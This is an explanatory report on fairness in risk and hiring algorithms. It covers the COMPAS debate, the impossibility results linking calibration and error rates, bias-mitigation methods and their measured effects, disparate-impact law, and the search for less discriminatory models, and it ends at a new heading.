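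The developer, Northpointe, replied that a higher score was equally predictive for both races. The same table supports this, showing that 63% of higher-scoring black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of higher-scoring white defendants (505 of 854) had a new arrest. Both were right about their own measure. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again and compared their scores, whereas Northpointe grouped them by score and compared how often they were arrested again.

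Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had misapplied the two-year limit, which raised the overall rearrest rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the share of people with higher scores who were rearrested, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap in false positives between black and white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants who had no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

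### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from the equality Northpointe was defending. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of positive predictions that are right, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In any group,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. Suppose a tool flags 60% of reoffenders, so that FNR is 0.4, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In a group of 100 people with a base rate of 50%, it correctly flags 30 of the 50 reoffenders. Those 30 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 20 out of 50 non-reoffenders, or 40%.

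In a second group of 100, the base rate is 30%. The tool correctly flags 18 of the 30 reoffenders and wrongly flags 12 of the 70 non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate is only 17%. The tool detects the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its warnings are equally reliable. The false positive rate is still higher in the group with the higher base rate, because that group has more false alarms and fewer non-reoffenders.

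In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (63%) and detection rate (72%) for white defendants as it had for black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the black rate of 45%. Chouldechova also calculated that lowering the black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping PPV equal would have meant missing about 70% of black reoffenders, compared with the 28% COMPAS actually missed.

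Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across the groups for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

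To see why, let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome, *y* the average score of people with it, and *p* the share of the group that has it. If the scores are calibrated within a group, they add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. This rearranges to 1 − *y* = *x*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different *p*, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the scores are never wrong. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so a judge who estimates risk unaided faces the same limit.

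Equal selection rates also conflict with other definitions of fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) identifies random selection as the only way to combine equal selection rates with equal error rates in that case. If error rates are equal, any system that picks people with the outcome more often than people without it will pick a larger share of the group with the higher base rate.

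### Are the recorded base rates right?

One reply is that the recorded base rates may be biased. ProPublica's data record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Uneven policing can make a fair tool look unfair. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B. The recorded reoffending rates are then 40% and 25%. Suppose also that a tool flags 60% of true reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, and that being flagged does not affect the chance of arrest. Of the people it flags, 60% in A and 38% in B are arrested, and its false positive rates, measured against arrests, are 27% and 33%. An auditor would conclude that the tool was biased against B. If the developer then recalibrated it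 to match arrests, it would rate A, the more heavily policed group, as riskier than B, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this problem to challenge the usual objection that making a risk tool treat groups more equally reduces its accuracy, so more dangerous people go free. They respond that accuracy here means how well the tool predicts rearrest. If police arrest black people too readily, a change that makes a tool worse at predicting arrests need not make it worse at predicting crime. They cite estimates that black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests, and a meta-analysis that found police more likely to arrest black suspects than white ones.

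They also trained ordinary statistical models on COMPAS records, imposing either equal selection rates across groups or equal error rates, known as equalised odds. The table compares the predictions with recorded rearrests. Each constrained model has its own unconstrained baseline.

| Model | Black people with no new arrest, rated high risk | Black people with a new arrest, rated low risk | Accuracy, black people | Accuracy, everyone else |
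|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63 of 359 | 107 of 262 | 73% | 76% |
| Equal selection rates | 2 of 359 | 250 of 262 | 59% | 72% |
| Baseline | 96 of 359 | 62 of 262 | 75% | 78% |
| Equalised odds | 27 of 359 | 133 of 262 | 74% | 78% |

The model with equal selection rates gives the argument little support. It rated about 98% of both groups low risk, so a judge would learn almost nothing from it. The result for equalised odds is more persuasive because accuracy hardly changed. However, the model made different kinds of errors. It wrongly rated 69 fewer black people high risk, but gave a low-risk rating to 71 more black people who were later arrested again.

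Neither result tests the main claim, because the data do not show who actually committed crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect, but argue that a correction no larger than the bias in arrests would not reduce public safety. They don't know how large that bias is. They estimate that black people's COMPAS scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, but the variables they list do not include the number of prior arrests. The argument is strongest for drug offences, because surveys measure drug use independently of the police.

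Changing the data to equalise the base rates can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues did this with hiring records. The standard measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### How close can a system get?

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but most people would accept small gaps. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps between groups of up to five percentage points in false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV. They found that many combinations of these values satisfy all three limits when the groups' base rates differ by less than 20 points, especially when the base rates are near 50%.

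COMPAS falls within that range. With its base rates, the formula allows a PPV of 64% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, detection rates of 50% and 55%, and false positive rates of 30% and 25%. This keeps all three gaps within five points, but the system would detect only half of black reoffenders, while COMPAS detected 72%.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for sets of people whose selection would meet the three limits. In the data on employment in New York, where base rates by race ranged from 42% to 50%, they found such a set however many people they selected. In the data on results in a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, they found none. The search used the true outcomes, which a real system does not have when it makes a decision. It can therefore show that fair selections exist,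 but not that a developer could train a model to find them.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a trained model's predictions to bring selection rates, error rates and PPV as close to equality as possible. In experiments, the method improved all three with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that, in tests on 18 real datasets, fairness definitions also conflicted less in practice than in theory.

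These findings are consistent with the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted gaps between groups shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. A five-point tolerance can therefore allow a system to satisfy several definitions at once where a half-point tolerance might not.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply one measure to the risk score and another to the decisions based on it. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Reich and Vijaykumar that a score can be calibrated for each group while the decisions have equal error rates across groups. This can require different cut-offs for different groups, which employment law forbids when the groups are defined by race or sex.

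### Which error does more harm?

If some inequality is unavoidable, it makes sense to equalise the error that does the most damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to three kinds of decision. If a screening test only triggers a second look, the main harm is missing someone, so equal false negative rates may matter most. If a court decides whether to detain someone, a false positive means jailing a person who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. If a doctor applies one threshold to a clinical score, the score must be calibrated to be usable.

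Chouldechova calculated how unequal error rates would affect punishment under a simple rule in which a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence. The average difference in punishment between black and white people who do not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's gap of 21 percentage points and a ten-month addition, black non-reoffenders would serve about two months more on average than white non-reoffenders. If a high score instead led to extra help, the same gap could benefit the group with the higher false positive rate.

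A false positive rate depends on who enters the system as well as on how it scores them, so a gap between groups does not by itself prove unfair scoring. Suppose Broward County had scored another 1,600 black people who all had low scores and were not arrested again. The black false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 24%, almost the same as the white rate, without any change to the existing scores.

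A calibrated tool can also be unfair. A tool that gave every black defendant the group's average risk, 51%, would be calibrated for black defendants as a group but would ignore all the differences between them. Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless give a good reason to want calibration. Without it, the same score means different risks for different groups, so a judge has an incentive to consider race when reading it.

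### Are these measures comparing the right things?

Structural critics argue that equalising any of these measures does not address the main injustice. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the bias in COMPAS as a symptom of unequal policing and sentencing, and say their results can support calls to stop using automated risk assessment in criminal justice. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* recommends removing the social causes of unequal base rates, which would also remove the mathematical conflict.

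Ferrara makes a different structural objection, that standard tests treat people as isolated cases when many systems affect people through their connections to one another. Software that recommends routes, for example, can improve traffic overall while taking customers away from the shops in one neighbourhood. Comparing error rates between groups of drivers would not reveal that harm.

The case for abolishing risk tools also depends on what would replace them, since judges would still have to decide whom to release. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that doing without COMPAS would disadvantage minorities less, but their experiment compared statistical models with COMPAS scores and did not measure the decisions of unaided judges. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools were generally more accurate than professional judgement. However, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research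 that put COMPAS's accuracy at around 65%, about the same as that of people with no expertise in criminal justice.

### Which measure does disparate-impact law resemble?

Equal selection rates is the definition of fairness closest to disparate-impact law, because a plaintiff usually begins by showing that a practice selects a smaller share of one group. COMPAS would do badly on this measure because it gave low scores to 41% of black defendants and 65% of white defendants, an impact ratio of 0.63. However, the employment, housing and credit statutes don't cover bail or sentencing. Chouldechova also considers equal selection rates suitable for employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

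Even in employment, the law does not require equal selection rates. Suppose 50% of applicants in one group and 30% in another would do the job well, and a screener has a PPV and a detection rate of 60% for both groups. It selects 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, so its impact ratio is 0.6. That is well below four-fifths, but the employer can still win at the later steps of the disparate-impact test.

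Calibration and PPV therefore matter mainly to the employer's defence, as evidence that a higher score predicts better work. The law does not separately require equal error rates, but a high false negative rate for one group could help a plaintiff argue that a better screener is possible. As with arrests, this evidence is only as reliable as the recorded outcome.

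## Which changes to data, training or thresholds reduce disparate impact?

A developer whose screener selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B can try to narrow the gap by changing the training data, the training objective, or the score cut-offs. Researchers call these changes bias mitigation. In models that predict from tables of records, they often narrow the gap with a modest loss of accuracy, but no method works best in every case. In a comparison of 11,000 models, the most effective method was to give each group its own cut-off, but US employment law forbids setting different cut-offs by race or sex.

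### Fixing the data itself

If a model has learned from a bad label, the most direct remedy is to replace the label. The maker of the hospital software eliminated most of the gap in illness between black and white patients with the same risk score by having the software predict a mix of cost and health instead of cost alone. An employer could similarly train a hiring model to predict later job performance instead of who was hired.

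Missing outcomes are harder to fix because someone has to collect new data. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 30% of the applicants it rejects from one group would default. The lender could approve 100 of them at random. If 12 default, the true rate is probably between 6% and 18%, so the model has overestimated the risk. The lender loses money on 12 loans but gets repayment data that its old records couldn't include, because those applicants were rejected.

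A developer can also change labels that seem to reflect prejudice. In the "massaging" method that Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, a preliminary model ranks everyone in the training data. The developer then relabels the highest-ranked rejected people in the disadvantaged group as hired, and the same number of the lowest-ranked hires in the other group as rejected, until the hiring rates match. If the records show 180 hires among 600 applicants in A and 80 among 400 in B, changing 24 labels in each group leaves 156 hires in A and 104 in B, or 26% of each.

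*Pre-processing Algorithms*, a chapter of a course on fair machine learning, says this can be seen as an attempt to mitigate historical bias. But nothing in the method shows that any of the 48 original decisions was wrong. If B's lower rate came from a real difference in qualifications, the new labels are less accurate than the old ones.

### Reweighing the records

Reweighing, also from Kamiran and Calders, balances the records without changing any labels, by making some records count more than others during training. According to the documentation of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, each combination of group and label gets a different weight. The weight is the number of records expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Overall, 260 of the 1,000 applicants were hired, so the expected hiring rate is 26% in both groups.

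| Records | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, group A | 180 | 156 | 0.87 |
| Hired, group B | 80 | 104 | 1.30 |
| Rejected, group A | 420 | 444 | 1.06 |
| Rejected, group B | 320 | 296 | 0.93 |

With these weights, both groups have a hiring rate of 26%. A mistake about somebody hired from B counts 1.5 times as much in training as a mistake about somebody hired from A. If the training software does not accept weights, the developer can duplicate or drop records in the same proportions.

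Reweighing can greatly change who is hired, depending on the cut-off. In the earlier example with 2,000 applicants, the model's estimates for qualified people were 80% in group A and 40% in group B, so with a 50% cut-off it hired nobody from B. After reweighing, the estimates would be 72% and 53%, so it would hire every qualified applicant. With a 60% cut-off, it would still hire nobody from B. Reweighing makes the two groups' overall hiring rates equal in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee equal estimates for equally qualified people.

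### Repairing the inputs

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed a different method in 2015, which changes each input so that it reveals less about a person's group. The software finds each person's percentile within their own group, then replaces their value with one shared by everyone at that percentile. With two groups, the shared value is the midpoint between the groups' values at that percentile.

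Suppose scores on a typing test average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Someone one standard deviation above their group's average scores 70 in A or 60 in B, and the repair changes both scores to 65. The order within each group stays the same. But if one applicant from each group scored 60, the one from A drops to 55 and the one from B rises to 65.

If the test measures typing ability accurately, the repair discards useful information. A developer can limit the loss by only partly repairing the scores. The method also treats each input separately, so a combination of repaired inputs may still reveal an applicant's group. The software also needs data on each new applicant's group to repair their scores.

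### Changing the goal of training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error. A developer can add a penalty for disparity, so that training minimises

average error + λ × |average score in A − average score in B|

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Suppose one model has an average error of 0.40 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.42 and a gap of 0.03. If λ is zero, training selects the first model. If λ is 0.5, adding half the gap to the error gives 0.45 for the first model and 0.435 for the second, so training selects the second. The developer can instead set a constraint, so that training minimises the error among models whose gap is no more than, say, 0.02. The developer can also replace the gap in scores with another measure, such as the gap in false negative rates.

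Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions. The first model is trained to minimise

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

so it benefits from predicting well and from making the adversary guess badly. The two models improve in turn. If the process succeeds, the predictions contain little information about group membership.

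Developers need data on people's groups to train a model with penalties, constraints, adversaries, reweighing or relabelling. The finished model doesn't require a new applicant's group unless the developer has included it as an input.

### Setting a cut-off for each group

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. Suppose again that scores average 60 in group A and about 55 in group B, with a standard deviation of 15. With a single cut-off of 68, the employer selects 180 people from A and 80 from B. If it raises A's cut-off to about 70 and lowers B's to about 65, it still selects 260 people, but 156 are from A and 104 from B.

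Hardt, Price and Srebro analysed this method in 2016 and used it to equalise error rates. In the earlier example where the employer tried out all the applicants, the screener rejected 37.5% of the good workers in group A and 60% of those in group B. Lowering B's cut-off until the screener rejected 37.5% of B's good workers too would let through 100 of the 160 instead of 64, but it would also let through more people who were not good at the job.

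Equalising both false positive and false negative rates between groups A and B is harder than equalising only one of them, and may require a lottery in which applicants with certain scores have a fixed chance of selection. If the scores are less informative about group B than about group A, no cut-off can make decisions about B as accurate as decisions about A. Equalising both error rates then requires making decisions about A less accurate.

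In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) took the most accurate model for each of six datasets and adjusted its cut-offs by group. At any given gap in error rates, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as any other method they tried. Many researchers have assumed that more sophisticated methods must do better than group cut-offs. The tests used 11,000 models, and the datasets covered 49,000 to 2.3 million people each.

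Earlier studies often compared methods that started from models of different quality or left different gaps. To make the comparison fair, Cruz and Hardt removed the effect of each mitigation method by choosing the cut-offs that gave its model the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness, which showed how good the underlying scores were. Their result agrees with a theorem of Hardt, Price and Srebro that group cut-offs are close to optimal if the scores are close to the best possible predictions. The result applies to tables of records and to gaps in error rates, and may not hold for images or text.

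### How often do the methods work?

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases. Predictive performance fell significantly in 42% to 66% of cases, depending on the measure. Fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of cases. The best method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

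More recent results also depend heavily on the task. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on three standard datasets and averaged the results over four types of model. The table shows five of the methods on two tasks, which are to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 and whether defendants will reoffend. The gap is the difference between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

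| Method | Income: accuracy | Income: gap | Reoffending: accuracy | Reoffending: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 84.9% | 18.1 | 64.6% | 28.4 |
| Weakening correlations with sex in the training data | 84.5% | 13.3 | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Combining models trained on original and sex-swapped records | 84.7% | 13.0 | 64.8% | 14.5 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 65.0% | 34.8 |
| Changing decisions to equalise error rates | 82.6% | 10.5 | 60.9% | 4.0 |
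| Changing decisions near the cut-off | 77.6% | 3.6 | 64.7% | 5.7 |

Adversarial training nearly removed the gap in the income task but widened it in the reoffending task. In the income task, it also widened another gap: among people who actually earned more than $50,000, the difference between men's and women's chances of a correct prediction rose from 9.6 to 21.8 percentage points.

On average, the eight methods reduced the income gap from 18.1 to 10.8 points and cost 1.5 points of accuracy. In the reoffending task they more than halved the gap and cost 0.2 points. These costs are measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. (Li and colleagues also tried giving a language model 16 examples and asking it to make the predictions. Its average accuracy was lower and its gaps were about twice as large.)

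In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on a much wider range of data, training 5,440 models on 44 datasets. The methods included group cut-offs and Feldman and colleagues' repair. Many of the changes in fairness and performance were no larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods' ranking varied by dataset, and none was consistently best.

This result seems to conflict with Cruz and Hardt's because the two come from different comparisons. Simson and colleagues applied cut-offs to a simple standard model and compared the methods as a practitioner might use them off the shelf. Cruz and Hardt started from the most accurate model they could find and compared methods at the same level of disparity. Cut-offs may therefore be the best way to use good scores but little help to a developer whose scores are poor.

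The choice of method also depends on whether the aim is to reduce gaps in selection rates or in error rates. When d'Alosio and Moussa compared methods on five datasets, reweighing a standard statistical model gave the best combinations of accuracy and equal selection rates. When they measured error rates instead, a method that adjusts decisions to equalise those rates did best.

### Do the gains last on new data?

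A model can satisfy a fairness requirement on its training data and fail it on new applicants. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, explains the extreme case of a model that fits its training data perfectly. The model makes no errors there for either group, so a constraint on error rates has nothing to correct. The gap in error rates appears when the model makes mistakes on new people. This happened with decision trees and two other common types of model on standard datasets with their default settings. Choosing group cut-offs on data the model has not seen avoids the problem.

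The gains can also shrink in less extreme cases. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on the COMPAS data with three kinds of fairness penalty. With each penalty, the gap between men and women was larger on new data than in training, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties doubled the increase from training to new data compared with ordinary training.

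Laakom and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much the gap can grow on average. The limit depends partly on the sizes of the two groups, *n*_A and *n*_B, through the term 1/(*n*_A + 2) + 1/(*n*_B + 2), so the guarantee is weakest when one group is a small minority. With 500 people in each group, the term is about 0.004. With 950 in one and 50 in the other, it is about 0.020, or five times as large.

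Unrealistic test data can understate disparate impact. Many studies of bias mitigation in language models use test sets with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. When Li and colleagues replaced such a test set with a realistic one, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled.

### Who gains and who loses?

The gap in selection rates can shrink because the disadvantaged group's rate rises, the advantaged group's rate falls, or both. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight bias-reduction methods on 32 tasks, each involving one protected trait. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of the 256 results and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. Reweighing, for example, raised the disadvantaged group's average rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the advantaged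 group's from 48.9% to 44.6%.

In 61% of the results, a significantly larger share of the disadvantaged group's unqualified members also received favourable decisions. This does not always benefit them. In lending, for example, they may end up with debts they cannot repay.

The pattern was similar for groups defined by two traits, such as race and sex. The selection rate of the least favoured of the four groups rose significantly in 57 of 84 results and fell in four. The most favoured group's rate fell in 41 and rose in 15. For the second most favoured group, rises and falls were about equally common. Mitigation can therefore help the least favoured group while having unpredictable effects on groups in the middle.

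Other studies have found mitigation that helps nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down", which means achieving equality by making results worse for the better-off group without improving them for the other. Suppose a cancer test detects 90% of cases in group A and 80% in group B. Ignoring enough positive results in A to lower its detection rate to 80% would make the rates equal, but 100 more cancers would be missed for every 1,000 patients with cancer in A.

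Chen and colleagues cite studies of image and text models in which mitigation lowered performance for all groups, or harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. They suggest those models fit their training data too closely, so their fairness did not carry over to new data. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, models made errors on 9% of the training data, and mitigation affected each group similarly on training data and new data.

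Chen and colleagues also tried applying one method only to the disadvantaged group, leaving predictions for everyone else unchanged. The disadvantaged group gained as much as before, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was usually about the same. However, in half of the tasks the gap in selection rates was significantly larger than when they applied the method to everyone. The approach also raised the overall share of favourable decisions by 3.3 percentage points on average. A bank with money to lend may be able to do that, but an employer with 260 vacancies cannot give more of them to group B without giving fewer to group A.

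### Why deleting the protected field often fails

Kamiran and Calders also list the simplest approach, deleting the protected trait from the data, but other inputs can act as proxies for the trait, as the Amazon and hospital cases showed. The strength of those proxies also affects the other methods. Simson and colleagues looked for features of a dataset that predicted how a method would perform. For all seven methods, one influential feature was how easily the protected trait could be guessed from the other inputs.

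Deleting the field for a protected trait, such as sex, can also make a model less accurate about the group the deletion is meant to protect. Suppose 60% of people without a career break do well in a job. Among men with a break the figure is 40%, but among women with a break it is still 60%, because most of their breaks were for child care. If equal numbers of men and women have had breaks, a model without data on sex will give everyone with a break a 50% chance, which is 10 points too low for the women and 10 points too high for the men. A model that used sex could correct this, but it would give identical résumés different scores because of sex.

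A developer who deletes the protected-attribute field, such as race or sex, cannot measure disparities or reweight the records. The usual compromise is to keep the field for training and testing but not use it as a model input.

### When the remedy may itself be discrimination

Methods that use an applicant's group at the moment of decision carry the greatest legal risk. Title VII's 1991 ban on different cut-offs also covers adjusting scores or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests. Congress was responding to race-norming. In the 1980s the U.S. Employment Service, which referred jobseekers to employers, reported aptitude-test results as percentiles within each person's racial group. Feldman and colleagues' repair method does nearly the same calculation.

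For race and sex, the ban rules out the most effective method in Cruz and Hardt's comparison if a résumé screener counts as an employment-related test. It does not cover age or disability, or apply to lending or housing. But a lender that set a lower cut-off for one race would still face a claim of disparate treatment.

The law is less clear about methods that use group membership only while building the model. The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which concerned promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.54. No black candidate scored high enough to be promoted to the posts then vacant. The city threw out the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

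The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It accepted that the gap was large enough to start a disparate-impact case, but held that the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

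Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, relies on this distinction in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) to argue that a developer can consider race while designing a model without treating applicants differently because of it. A developer has to choose a label, a set of records and a list of inputs, and no combination is the neutral one that applicants have a right to. The New Haven firefighters had studied for an exam and earned results that the city took away. People who apply after an employer has revised its screener have lost nothing comparable, and the finished model applies the same rule to all of them. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has also argued that the law leaves more room for using race in building algorithms than many people assume.

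Disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision as well as on its inputs. If a developer increases a fairness penalty until fewer white applicants are selected, race is part of the reason for the result, even if the software never receives anyone's race. A court would rule against an employer that deliberately chose a proxy for race to exclude black applicants, and it would need a reason to allow a proxy chosen to help them.

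Technical research partly supports this reply. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova showed in 2018 that a model trained to equalise outcomes between groups, without taking group membership as an input, can do so by rewarding proxies for it. In their simulated hiring data, women tended to have longer hair, and the adjusted model favoured long hair. This helped some long-haired men and hurt some short-haired women. *OxonFair* describes a related technique that predicts people's groups, sets cut-offs for the predicted groups and builds the result into a single model. That model doesn't take an applicant's race or sex as an input, but it is designed to imitate group cut-offs.

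In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy, leaving in place a ruling for the school. Officials had adopted the policy partly to increase diversity, but it did not consider individual applicants' race. The Court's refusal to hear the case sets no precedent. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), however, the Court held unanimously that members of majority groups do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a Title VII claim. Majority-group job applicants who lose places because of bias mitigation can therefore sue on the same terms as other applicants.

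Kim's argument is strongest when a change corrects a demonstrable error. An employer that replaces the label "hired" with a better measure of job performance can defend the choice even if it has no effect on the racial gap. An employer that adjusts its model only until the impact ratio reaches 0.8 has a weaker defence, because its stopping point depends on race. Reweighing falls between these cases. It is easier to defend if the employer has evidence that its past decisions underrated qualified people in group B, but the difference in hiring rates alone is not enough to show that.

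## How do developers search for a less discriminatory algorithm?

A developer searches for a less discriminatory algorithm by training many versions of a model, discarding those that predict too poorly, and picking the remaining version with the smallest disparity. This can work because many models can be about equally accurate at the same task and still reject different people, a phenomenon called model multiplicity.

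Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 in each group would repay. In group A, one model wrongly approves 15 people and wrongly rejects 5, so it approves 60. In group B, it wrongly approves 5 and wrongly rejects 15, so it approves 40. A second model makes 10 mistakes of each kind in each group, so it approves 50 from each. Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants, but the first has an impact ratio of 0.67 and the second 1.0.

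*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this predictive multiplicity. The paper distinguishes this from procedural multiplicity, in which equally accurate models work differently inside but may reach the same decisions. Only predictive multiplicity can change selection rates.

Because of multiplicity, developers can use a computer to search for the less discriminatory alternative that a plaintiff must identify at the third step of the disparate-impact test. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that such an alternative almost always exists when a model has a disparate impact, because a developer who considered only accuracy would have found the fairest of the accurate models only by luck. They accept that the improvement may be small, especially if the original model makes few mistakes.

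### The search, step by step

1. Choose the business measure and the tolerance before seeing any results. A lender might measure accuracy in predicting default and accept a loss of up to 1 percentage point.
2. Train many variants. The developer can change the inputs, the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how deep a decision tree may grow) or the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.
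3. Measure each variant's accuracy and impact ratio on data that the training did not use, and plot one against the other.
4. Among the variants within the tolerance, choose the one with the highest impact ratio, after checking that it does not create a disparity for some other group.
5. Test the chosen model on fresh data that played no part in training or choosing.

The figures in this example are invented.

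| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 85.0% | 0.74 |
| New random seed | 84.9% | 0.78 |
| Without time in current job | 84.6% | 0.84 |
| Shallower decision trees | 84.3% | 0.81 |
| Without three inputs about family wealth | 82.9% | 0.93 |

The lender can ignore the model with shallower trees, because the model that omits time in current job is both more accurate and less discriminatory. The choice among the remaining models depends on the lender's tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, the lender chooses the model that omits time in current job. With a tolerance of 2.5 points it would choose the last model, and with no tolerance it would keep the current one.

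Suppose that on fresh data the current model's impact ratio is 0.75 and the chosen model's is 0.81. The improvement has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06. Some shrinkage is normal because the lender picked the model with the best result, and the best result is usually due partly to luck.

### When can the search stop?

A lender could always train one more model, so critics object that the search has no natural end. Hays and colleagues propose that the developer stop when the expected reduction in disparity from training another model falls below a threshold, γ (gamma). The developer sets γ by comparing the cost of training another model with the value of reducing the disparity.

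The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The developer knows neither number but can put an upper limit on each. If the smallest gap in selection rates so far is *u*, the improvement cannot exceed *u*, because the gap cannot fall below zero. For the chance of an improvement after *t* models, Hays and colleagues proved the limit

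*p*_t = 1 − [(*t* − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1))

where δ (delta) is the risk of error the developer accepts, such as 5%. The developer stops when *u* × *p*_t is less than γ.

Suppose the smallest gap so far is 8 percentage points. After 100 models, *p*_t is about 7.4%, so one more model would reduce the gap by at most 0.6 points on average. After 1,000 models, that limit falls to about 0.08 points. These limits are cautious because they allow for an unlucky run of early models and stay valid no matter how often the developer checks them.

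The guarantee holds only if the models come from one fixed random procedure, which means the developer can't use early results to guide later training. Every candidate must also meet the business standard. Finally, the amount by which chance makes the best model's measured gap smaller than its true gap must not shrink as the search goes on.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets, covering income, employment and mortgages. They used three common types of model: logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew 3,000 records, trained 5,000 models on parts of them, and repeated this 45 times with new records. They measured each model's true accuracy and disparity on the complete dataset.

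The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20% between the most and least discriminatory models. Accuracy differed by less than 5% for almost every combination of model type and dataset. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest disparity could reduce accuracy by about 5%. After about 60 models, each further model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases fewer than 10 models were enough to reach that point. The stopping rule usually ended the search tens of models later than a developer with full knowledge would have, and later still for logistic regression and for the mortgage data.

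The 20% spread is between the extremes of thousands of models, so a lender that starts with a typical model should expect a smaller gain. Lenders also train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which should make their models more alike. Computing costs are less of an obstacle for small datasets. Hays and colleagues estimate that the roughly 4 million models in their experiments would cost about $165 to train on rented computers.

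The rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. A lender that has exhausted those may still reduce the disparity by collecting different data or choosing a different label.

### Does the chosen model only look fairer by chance?

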